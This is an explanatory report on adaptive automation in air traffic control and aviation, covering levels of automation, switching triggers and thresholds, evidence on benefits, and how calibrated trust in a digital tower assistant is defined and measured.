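# Calibrated trust, meaningful human control and consistent handover in adaptive automation

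## What is adaptive automation, and why does it raise questions of trust, control and handover?

Automation is the use of machines to do physical or mental work that people would otherwise do, such as an autopilot holding an aircraft's height and heading. Designers usually decide in advance which tasks the machine does and which the person does, and this division then stays fixed. Adaptive automation itself changes the division during operation. In an air traffic control centre, for example, it might take over routine messages to pilots when traffic builds up and return them to the controller when traffic thins out. Much of the research concerns aircraft, air traffic control, ships and cars, where the demands on the operator vary widely and mistakes can kill.

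In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and designers in the post-war decades used such lists to make a fixed division of tasks between them. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the alternative, adaptive allocation, back to the computer pioneer J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. In the 1980s several researchers, including Hancock, proposed that the machine's share of the work should change with the demands of the moment. A US Navy programme on cockpits then paid for much of the early experimental work.

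### Levels of automation

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The usual scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, sets out the levels, which in plain words are these:

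1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out the recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to report.
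10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal, though it looks small. If the operator is too busy to answer, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. No answer now counts as consent, and busy operators usually don't answer.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar display automates most of the information gathering but leaves the choice of action to a person, while an autopilot carries out actions that the pilot has chosen.

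On either scheme, static automation stays at one level. With adaptable automation, only the operator changes the level. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an autopilot, whose level the pilot can change at any time. With adaptive automation, the system changes the level. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) adds a hybrid form, in which either the operator or the system may start the change within defined limits. However, *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 studies, found that some of the literature also counts changes made by the operator as a form of adaptive automation.

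### What goes wrong with a fixed division

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

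Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more fundamental problem is that the plant has a computer because it decides faster than the operator, using more variables. The operator therefore cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

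Taking over is harder still. Physical skills decay without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. After a few years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. An operator who must take over at once also has no time to learn the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators are also called on when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

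This argument draws on earlier studies and plant experience, and it does not show how large the losses are. Later evidence suggests that they are real but avoidable. In his part of the history by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens describes the conventional view that more automation improves performance in routine conditions but worsens it when the automation fails, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447. But he and others reported in 2010 that systems with more automation did not necessarily leave people worse at dealing with failures. He suspects that good displays and training are the reason.

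### Workload, situation awareness and reliance

This discussion relies mainly on two concepts, workload and situation awareness. Workload is the mental demand of the work relative to the operator's capacity. It can be too high, or so low that the operator gets bored and loses focus on the task. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and bodily signals such as heart rate and brain activity. Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An air traffic controller does all three when they see two aircraft on the radar, understand that both are heading for the same runway and predict that they will reach it at the same time.

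The problem is that automation tends to lower both at once. Wickens distinguishes two ways awareness suffers. Operators who rely too heavily on the machine stop looking, so they fail to perceive what is happening. They also remember actions less well when they did not take them themselves, so they understand less about how the current situation arose.

Adaptive automation was meant to keep the operator's workload manageable while keeping them alert and practised. The system takes tasks from the operator when demand is high and gives them back when it falls. Bainbridge had already suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and had listed help under high load among the possible uses of computers. Adaptive automation combines these ideas and automates the timing. Deciding what should trigger each change is a separate design problem.

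Parasuraman, surveying the experiments in the same history, concluded that adaptive automation at least partly relieves unbalanced workload, complacency and reduced situation awareness. Saghafian and colleagues are more guarded. They found better overall performance in many of their 14 studies, but no consistent evidence across different settings. They also point out that most research on the effects of automation takes place under normal conditions, and much less of it during the breakdowns that worried Bainbridge.

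These benefits depend on reliance, meaning what operators accept from the machine or leave to it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation so much that monitoring fails or judgement becomes biased, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. Bainbridge's operator, whose job consists of the tasks left over after automation, suffers from this abuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

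Disuse is often a reasonable response to bad design. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause it, and that many false alarms occur because designers forget how rare the real event is. Suppose something blocks a runway on one landing in a thousand, and a sensor detects every such case but also gives a false alarm on two per cent of clear runways. Ten thousand landings will produce ten true alarms and about two hundred false ones. Although the sensor is right on 98 per cent of landings, about twenty of every twenty-one alarms a controller hears will be false.

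### An assistant in a remote tower

In a remote control tower, the controller watches the airport on screens instead of through a window. Cameras at the airport send a view of the whole horizon to a building that may be far away, where the screens sit beside the radar and the electronic strips for each flight. This lets one controller look after two small airports, which saves money in thinly populated regions. The work is easy when only one airport has traffic. When both do, the controller may have to keep a simple arrival waiting in the air because the other airport needs all their attention.

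The European research project HAIKU included a digital assistant for this kind of work. The project ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to the *HAIKU* entry in TRIMIS, a European database of transport research. According to the *HAIKU* page of Linköping University, a project partner, the assistant is meant to help with routine and repetitive tasks for aircraft on approach. In Kirwan's first description, the assistant carries out repetitive tasks for a remote tower while the controller monitors and intervenes when something abnormal happens, such as an aircraft breaking off its landing or failing to leave the runway. The controller is in charge, but the assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

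Kirwan's later account of the tower prototype is narrower, describing a neural network that works out the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. If an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected and closes the gap for a take-off, the assistant moves the landing ahead of the departure and can explain why on request. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the new order takes effect. The two accounts describe different tasks, but in both the assistant acts if the controller does not respond.

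In a separate Swedish project, described in *Digital Tower Assistant Functionality and Design*, Lundin Palmerius, Henriksson and colleagues put five experienced controllers in a simulator with two airports and an assistant called DiTA. A human supervisor made DiTA's decisions, either secretly or openly. A little over nine minutes into the session, as traffic grew at one airport, an aircraft approached the other. A sound and a message told the controller to activate DiTA or handle the pilot themselves. All five activated it, though some needed several reminders. DiTA then sent the pilot the routine clearances (permissions for each step of the approach) and displayed each one. If the aircraft strayed a little from its path, DiTA would ask the pilot to correct it. If it strayed further, DiTA would try to send it into a holding pattern, a waiting loop in the air, and alert the controller. In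 a second session, the sensors reported something on the runway and DiTA sent the aircraft to hold, which gives the controller time to finish their current task before attending to the problem.

DiTA starts only when the controller activates it, so it is adaptable. Veyrié and colleagues have designed an adaptive assistant, CODA, for controllers who handle aircraft en route between airports. CODA moves between three modes according to traffic, task load and the controller's estimated readiness. In the lowest mode, it monitors and informs. In the middle mode, it recommends a task and waits for confirmation. In the highest mode, it starts the task and notifies the controller, who can veto it. CODA handles only supporting tasks, and the controller alone remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

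Adding mode changes of this kind completes the remote tower example. One controller is responsible for two airports. An assistant issues routine clearances at the quieter one unless the controller vetoes them, and its share of the work rises and falls with the traffic.

### What a changing division does to trust, control and handover

Such a system must meet three requirements. Calibrated trust means the controller's trust matches what the assistant can do in each situation, not just on average. Meaningful human control means the system responds to human reasons, and an identifiable person can understand and answer for what it does. Consistent handover means tasks and authority pass between person and machine only under conditions that everyone involved knows in advance.

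Fixed automation has to meet these requirements too, but the controller works with the same system every day. An adaptive assistant is good at some of its tasks and poor at others, and the mix changes by the hour. It may be excellent with a lone arrival in clear weather and untried with two arrivals in fog. So the controller needs several estimates of its competence and has to know which one applies now. Evidence for those estimates is also hard to gather, because the assistant does its more demanding tasks when traffic is heavy, which is when the controller has the least attention to spare for watching how well it does them.

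The controller's role also varies. Within half an hour, the same person may issue clearances, then approve clearances that the assistant proposes, then only hold a veto over clearances that the assistant sends. Formally, they are in charge throughout. But suppose the assistant clears an aircraft to land while the controller is talking to a pilot at the other airport, and the veto period runs out with no objection. Did the controller decide that the aircraft should land? Under the rules, they may be responsible for the clearance even though they never considered it.

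Adaptive automation also makes the timing of a handover harder to predict. Controllers who change shifts know when the change will come, and the one taking over can arrive early. When traffic, or a sensor's estimate of the controller's state, triggers the transfer, it can come at any minute and in either direction. A controller who misses it may believe that the assistant is handling an aircraft that nobody is handling, or may give a pilot an instruction that contradicts the assistant's last one. The difficulty of a handback, a transfer from machine to person, also depends on the reason for it. If the assistant returns a task because traffic has thinned, the controller has time to take it up. If it returns the task because it has met something outside its competence, the controller is probably busy at the other airport, has not followed the approach, and must take over an aircraft with a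 problem without a quarter of an hour to build up a picture of it.

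## How does the system decide when to change who does what?

An adaptive system changes the division of tasks by repeating a short loop. The US Army report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into monitoring, estimation and adaptation.

Monitoring means collecting data about the operator and the work. In a remote tower, the data might include the number of aircraft at each airport, where the controller is looking, their heart rate and how quickly they answer pilots. In the estimation step, the system uses the data to estimate something no sensor can measure directly, usually workload. In the adaptation step, it compares that estimate with a limit. If workload is too high, the system takes a task from the controller, and if it is too low, the system gives one back. Either change affects the controller's workload and therefore the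 next measurements.

CODA, the assistant for en-route controllers, shows how this works in detail. Veyrié and colleagues give it three indices: the complexity of the traffic, the load from routine tasks, and the controller's need for support, which a separate system estimates from bodily signals and behaviour. Each index has a level of 1, 2 or 3 (low, medium or high) for the present and another for the near future. CODA combines the two levels into a score:

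score = (weight₁ × current level) + (weight₂ × predicted level)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose they are equal, and traffic is medium (2) now but about to become high (3). The traffic score is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. CODA uses the highest of the three scores, so heavy traffic can change the mode even if the other two scores are low.

CODA also needs a sufficiently confident estimate of the controller's state to enter its highest mode, in which it starts tasks itself. It leaves that mode if it loses the estimate. The designers intend this as a precaution, but it means that a loose sensor during a traffic peak can give the controller more to approve.

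Estimating the operator's state is the weakest step. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a critical review, points out that identifying a mental state, predicting harm and justifying intervention each need their own evidence beyond a credible measurement. A controller whose heart rate rises may be overloaded, or may just have climbed the stairs. An overloaded controller may still be coping. Even if a controller is about to make a mistake, suddenly changing who does what could make that mistake more likely.

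Some researchers therefore try to predict performance directly. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites initial evidence that an operator's state predicts how long they take to resolve aircraft conflicts that the automation has missed. In its own experiment, people with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them than people with less.

### Kinds of trigger

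O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, describe several kinds of trigger. The main ones differ in what they detect, how late they are and how they fail:

| Trigger | What it detects | How late it is | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the world | A known situation, such as a second aircraft on approach | Immediate, or early if there is a forecast | The event does not overload everyone, and overload can have other causes |
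| Operator performance | Slow, missing or wrong actions | Late, because performance has already dropped | Deliberate waiting looks like overload |
| Physiological signals | Bodily changes that accompany workload or fatigue | Seconds to half a minute, depending on averaging | Signals are noisy and differ between people |
| Workload model | The demand of the current tasks, according to a calculation | Immediate, or slightly early if the next tasks are known | The model does not know that the operator is tired |
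| Combination | Whatever its parts detect | As late as the slowest part, if all must agree | It misses more if all must agree, and gives more false alarms if one is enough |

Event triggers are the easiest for the controller to anticipate, because they can see the event too. However, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) point out in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* that using such triggers means assuming in advance that the event will make workload too high.

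Performance triggers are harder to interpret. Veyrié and colleagues note that controllers sometimes delay an instruction on purpose so they can decide the order of the aircraft later. A system that measures response times could wrongly classify this delay as overload. Performance triggers can also be unpleasant to work with. Johnson (2025) reviews experiments in *Teaming With Technology* and says operators may worry that the system will take over whenever they falter, which adds to their frustration. One possible improvement is to react to a change in performance instead of a fixed level. Montgomery's *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* found that this improved performance and reduced errors about which mode the system was in, but slightly worsened performance on a secondary task.

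Physiological triggers can work continuously, even when the operator isn't doing anything visible. Aricò and colleagues used an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their system analysed the signal in two-second pieces and averaged the results over 30 seconds so that it would not react to every fluctuation. The averaging also slows its response. If workload suddenly jumps from easy to hard, the average takes about 15 seconds to move halfway to the new level.

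Vogl and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to turn raw physiological signals into useful actions. Their simulator instead used a workload model that calculates how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. They worked out scores in advance for all 192 combinations of tasks, so the system could show workload over the past ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. The projection relied on the simulator's scenario file, which lists what will happen next, whereas a real control tower has only forecasts.

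How well a trigger works also depends on the change it sets off. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared two triggers, performance and heart rate, and two kinds of handover, whole-task and partial. Heart rate combined with a partial handover led to about 114 per cent more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from each other. So heart rate was a poor trigger for partial handovers but an acceptable one for whole-task handovers.

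### Why control can flip back and forth

Under the simplest rule, the assistant takes a task when workload rises above a threshold and returns it when workload falls below the same threshold. O'Hara and Higgins warn that if the measurement fluctuates around the threshold, the division of tasks may change every few seconds. They expect this to be worse with physiological signals, which can rise and fall quickly. They also cite research showing that operators often fail to notice when automation changes mode.

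Suppose the system measures a controller's workload every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and an assistant takes the task above 70 and returns it below 70. If the readings are 68, 72, 69, 71, 68 and 73, the task changes hands five times in 50 seconds, although the workload has hardly changed. If the assistant instead returns the task only below 60, the task changes hands once with the same readings. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to keep the heating from constantly switching on and off.

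Like noise, effective help from the assistant can cause flipping. It lowers workload, and that drop can trigger the return of the task. Aricò and colleagues show a recording from one participant in which the brain-based workload index fell when the help came on. If help lowers workload from 72 to 57, even the rule with two thresholds will return the task. Workload then goes back up to 72, and the cycle starts again. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be larger than the effect of the help.

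A minimum holding time limits any remaining flipping. After each change, the system keeps the new division of tasks for, say, two minutes, unless the controller overrides it. CODA instead delays the change until its score has stayed past the threshold for a set period, which is at least as long for reducing automation as for increasing it. Either method caps the number of changes per hour.

These remedies have drawbacks. With a waiting time of 30 seconds, a controller who is overloaded for 20 seconds gets no help. With two thresholds, the controller can't tell from their workload alone who has the task, so the display has to show it. At a workload of 65, for example, the assistant has the task if workload last crossed the upper threshold, and the controller has it if workload last crossed the lower one.

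Designers have little evidence to help them choose the thresholds. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, a study of air traffic control, notes that few papers mention how their thresholds were set. It adds that a lower threshold causes more frequent changes, which affect workload, acceptance and performance. *The Impact Of Adaptive Automation Invoking Thresholds On Cognitive Workload* (2013) used a computer simulation to study the trade-off between workload and situation awareness. Depending on the threshold and the task load, an adaptive system may improve both or only one of them.

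### How often a good detector is wrong

Even with well-chosen thresholds, most changes may come at the wrong time because overload is rare. The false runway alarms in the previous section had the same problem. Suppose a controller works for 1,000 minutes over several shifts and is overloaded in 50 of them. A detector checks each one-minute window and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the controller is overloaded. It fires in 45 of the 50 overloaded minutes and in 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 firings, or 32 per cent, are correct.

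If each firing changes the division of tasks, the controller experiences a change about every seven minutes, and two out of three have no apparent reason. The controller can't learn to expect a change when busy, because most changes come at other times. This undermines consistent handover even if the system follows its rule perfectly, because the rule depends on the detector's output, which the controller can't predict.

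Real detectors may do worse. When Aricò and colleagues calibrated their system on easy and hard traffic, it was right 75 per cent of the time on average. At that accuracy, only about 14 per cent of the firings in the example above would be correct. Averaging over 30 seconds should help, but they report no accuracy figure for the system in use.

In theory, requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they fire together about 50 times, and about 40 of those are correct. However, together they miss about ten overloads, while one detector alone would miss five. In practice, their errors are also often related, since movement, for instance, might disturb two sensors at once.

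The harm from a false firing depends on what the system does next. Highlighting an aircraft on the radar screen does little harm. If the assistant takes over communication with a pilot, the controller has to notice, understand why and perhaps take it back. If the system asks for approval first, the controller has to answer an unnecessary question each time.

The controllers who reviewed CODA wanted five to six minutes' notice of mode changes, because they plan their traffic that far ahead. They found three minutes uncomfortable. Traffic forecasts may be able to provide enough notice, but a trigger based on the last 30 seconds of brain activity cannot. So the trigger that best detects an individual's overload may give them the least warning of a change in control.

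### Does adaptation help?

The broadest recent evidence comes from Johnson's review. It covers experiments and quasi-experiments with human participants, published between January 2000 and August 2025, that compared an adaptive condition with static automation or manual work. Each study had to report at least one numerical result on performance, safety, workload, trust or learning, with enough statistics to calculate an effect size. The search found 280 records, and 35 studies qualified.

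Johnson measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Positive values favour adaptive automation:

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider; no figures given |

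An effect of 0.35 means that the average participant with adaptive automation performed better than about 64 per cent of those without it. The safety results come mostly from indirect measures such as situation awareness scores, because accidents are rare in laboratory studies. There is very little evidence on skills, as only two studies tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference and the other found a slight decline.

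Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state brought the largest benefits, followed by event triggers, while performance triggers brought the smallest and least consistent benefits. But the paper gives no effect sizes for this comparison.

These averages do not show that the benefit comes from automatic switching. The review includes systems in which the operator makes the change, so some of the benefit may come from adaptable automation. It also pools comparisons with static automation and comparisons with manual work, and an adaptive system may beat manual work only because automation helps. The paper does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot separate these cases.

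Other reviews are broadly favourable but cautious. O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They also concluded that it helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, though research on this was limited. Saghafian and colleagues mention studies that found no significant difference in performance between adaptive and non-adaptive systems.

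The experiment by Aricò and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of adapting. Twelve student controllers in Toulouse, near the end of their three-year training, each handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios that went from easy to hard. In one scenario, the system changed the radar display when their brain activity indicated high workload. It hid irrelevant aircraft, showed only critical alarms, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling and made collision alerts more noticeable. The other scenario had none of these changes available.

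The help came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic, as intended. Participants also worked faster when it was available (p = 0.045). They rated their workload lower, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The brain-based index did fall significantly in hard traffic, but the same index controlled the help, so it is not an independent check. More importantly, the experiment did not test leaving the help on all the time. A less cluttered radar screen might be just as useful that way, in which case the brain signals added nothing. The system also changed only what the controllers saw and did not take over any of their tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about handovers.

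Newer trials have not settled the matter. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared manual control, static assistance and assistance that adapted to the operator's emotional state, in tasks where people operated robot arms remotely with both hands. In the first task, people with adaptive assistance reported fewer negative feelings than those with static assistance, but people working manually reported the fewest, and the lowest workload. The paper attributes the extra workload to learning how the assistance behaves. An average over both comparisons would hide that, at least at first, adaptive assistance does better than static assistance but worse than none.

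CODA's summary of its final validation reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, based on a small real-time simulation and an exercise with controllers. It gives no figures and does not specify the comparison. The experiment by Vogl and colleagues compared ways of handing over control but had no static condition. Adaptive systems can probably reduce workload, but there is much less evidence that they reduce it more than well-designed static automation does, and they would need that advantage to justify the extra handovers.

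### Learned and personal switching rules

A designer can write the switching rule by hand or let data determine parts of it. Aricò and colleagues used data for the estimate and the threshold. Before the experiment, each participant handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. An algorithm picked the features of that person's brain activity that best separated the two, then set a personal threshold. The rest of the rule was the same for everyone, with help turning on above the threshold and off below it.

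Veyrié and colleagues go further and describe a way to learn the rule itself. CODA has three indices, each with three levels, for the present and the near future. That makes 3⁶ = 729 possible situations, too many for a controller to memorise. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, sorts them into situations that call for more automation, less automation or no change. The designers limit it to four questions in a row, so it can contain at most 16 rules. People can read these rules, and the system can use them to explain a change, for example by reporting that traffic is about to become heavy.

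The quality of such a rule depends on the examples behind it. The project collected 215 judgements from its own partners, students and expert controllers, who each saw a combination of traffic, task load and mental state and chose what the assistant should do. The designers use these judgements to check and adjust the rules. The judgements reflect what people find reasonable, which matters for acceptance, but nobody observed the results of these choices, so the designers can't tell from them which changes prevent mistakes.

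A system's behaviour is harder to list in advance when it uses a language model. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a cockpit guidance system, estimates a pilot's workload from physiological signals in real time. A language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, produces the guidance from its designers' instructions, which contain aviation knowledge, rules for adapting and psychological theory. Pilots can read these instructions, but the instructions do not determine exactly what the system will do in each case, as the 16 rules of a small decision tree would.

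Personalisation can make the system fit the operator better but also make it less predictable. Saghafian and colleagues report that operators understand a system better when its design takes account of their cognitive abilities, but that too many adjustments disrupt them and harm performance. With personal thresholds, two controllers at the same desk with the same traffic could also get different divisions of tasks. A supervisor or a colleague taking over the shift could then no longer tell from the traffic what the assistant is doing.

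A rule that keeps learning during use can change after the controller has got used to it, so traffic that led to no handover on Monday might lead to one on Friday. Designers can avoid this by fixing the rule before use, then testing each update, announcing it and training controllers on it, as with a new procedure. The system then adapts more slowly to each person, but controllers know which rule is in force.

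## When is trust in an assistant calibrated, and what keeps it so?

Controllers who know which switching rule is in force still have to judge how well the assistant will do the work it takes over. Much of that judgement depends on trust. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A controller who can see that a runway is empty doesn't need to trust a sensor that reports it clear, but a controller in fog does.

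Other authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or even the state of being at risk. Lee and See organised these definitions with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. For example, a controller who has seen the assistant order arrivals well all week (belief) may feel able to count on it (attitude), plan to leave the next arrival to it (intention) and then do so (behaviour).

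How much an operator relies on an assistant doesn't depend only on trust. An operator may trust the assistant but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A controller too overloaded to do a task may leave it to an assistant they distrust. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the classic view that people are more likely to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A trainee might therefore hand over a task that an experienced controller keeps, even if both trust the assistant equally.

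Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a machine: calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. Trust beyond the machine's capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, while too little trust leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If an assistant's reliability ranges from 60 to 95 per cent but a controller's trust moves only between 78 and 82, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function (functional specificity) or moment (temporal specificity). A controller with specific trust might rely on the assistant for routine clearances but not for ordering arrivals, and rely on it less once fog comes in.

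Resolution and specificity matter most with an adaptive assistant, because its job changes with the circumstances.

### Two operators who each accept 80 per cent

Reliance is easier to observe than trust, and two error rates describe how well it matches the correctness of the assistant's outputs. Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts, and underreliance is the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) uses these rates for cases where the person and the machine at first disagree.

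Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Two operators respond to them as follows:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Overreliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
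| Underreliance | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Two operators, A and B, each accept 80 of 100 recommendations from an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time, so on average both look perfectly calibrated. But A accepts 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong recommendations, as if choosing at random. A therefore responds appropriately 68 times, fewer than the 80 A would have achieved by accepting everything. B accepts 76 right recommendations and only 4 wrong ones, and so responds appropriately 92 times.

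Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out signals from noise, gives a single measure of this difference. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, describes how the theory sorts operators' responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. If a hit is a right recommendation accepted and a false alarm is a wrong one accepted, the sensitivity, d′, is

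d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For A, both rates are 80 per cent and d′ is 0. For B, the rates are 95 and 20 per cent, so d′ is 1.64 − (−0.84), or about 2.5. An operator who becomes more trusting and accepts more of everything raises both rates, and d′ need not improve at all.

None of these measures accounts for how serious a mistake is. Rejecting a good landing order may cause a minute's delay, while accepting a clearance onto an occupied runway may kill people. An operator may therefore be sensible to reject many good recommendations to catch one dangerous one.

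### When reliability changes with the traffic

Suppose the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time in light traffic and 60 per cent of the time in heavy traffic. If it makes 100 recommendations in each, it is right 155 times out of 200, or 77.5 per cent. A controller who always expects 77.5 per cent is calibrated on average, but trusts the assistant 17.5 points too little in light traffic and 17.5 points too much in heavy traffic.

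This leads to worse decisions. Suppose the controller, working alone, would get 75 per cent right in either condition. Because the assistant's average of 77.5 per cent is higher, they accept every recommendation and get 155 decisions right out of 200. If they accepted recommendations only in light traffic and decided alone in heavy traffic, they would get 95 + 75 = 170 right. The controller knows the assistant's average reliability perfectly but gets 15 fewer decisions right because they don't know how that reliability varies with traffic.

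The average also depends on the mix of traffic. The assistant is right 88 per cent of the time if four-fifths of its recommendations come in light traffic, but only 67 per cent if four-fifths come in heavy traffic. Controllers who get to know the assistant in a quiet month would therefore expect too much of it in a busy one, even though the assistant has not changed. Adaptive automation makes this worse because it gives the assistant more to do in heavy traffic.

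People also find it hard to estimate separately how reliable each part of a system is. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones whose software judged each image. Participants could check the image before accepting the judgement. All four drones were always right for some participants, while others had one drone that was right only 70 per cent of the time.

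Participants without accuracy information did not trust the faulty drone significantly less than the others. Participants with it trusted the faulty drone much less, as they should. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more often, than people whose four drones were all perfect. So the information improved functional specificity but did not make it complete. In a control tower, an assistant that orders arrivals badly could also lose the controller's trust in its routine clearances, even if those are excellent.

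### What each measure of trust misses

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, with behaviour such as accepting recommendations, or with bodily signals such as gaze. Each captures something different:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The attitude, as the operator reports it | Changes during the task, and whether the attitude is justified |
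| Acceptance | Reliance on particular outputs | The reason for it, such as trust, haste or lack of an alternative |
| Gaze | How often the operator checks the assistant | What the operator understood, and why they looked away |

Questionnaires come closest to measuring trust as Lee and See define it, but stopping a controller to fill one in changes the work, and waiting until the end misses how trust changed along the way. Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, notes that questionnaires given at the end of an experiment sometimes misrepresent trust during it. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), most tools for measuring trust also depend on context, which makes it hard to compare a score from a ship with one from a cockpit.

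A questionnaire may also measure a person's general attitude to machines instead of their view of this particular assistant. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, describe a widely used model that separates a person's lasting tendency to trust automation from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned from experience. The lasting tendency can be a poor guide to behaviour. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent.

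Respondents also may not make the distinctions researchers want. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), participants asked about individual predictions by a medical AI had difficulty separating their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Some studies ask people directly whether their trust matches the system's performance, but Operator A might well report a perfect match. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used this method because it had no performance data, and acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires such data.

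Acceptance is easy to record, but it doesn't show reliance if the controller had already chosen the same landing order. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore have participants decide alone before they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, likewise records decisions before and after people use its interface. It separately measures how often people rightly follow the AI and how often they rightly stick to their own judgement. This method works well in a simulator, but few working controllers have time to make every decision twice.

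Researchers can infer even less from acceptance when the assistant acts unless someone vetoes it, as in the remote tower example. The record shows no veto whether the controller agrees with a clearance, trusts the assistant too much to check it, or is talking to another pilot.

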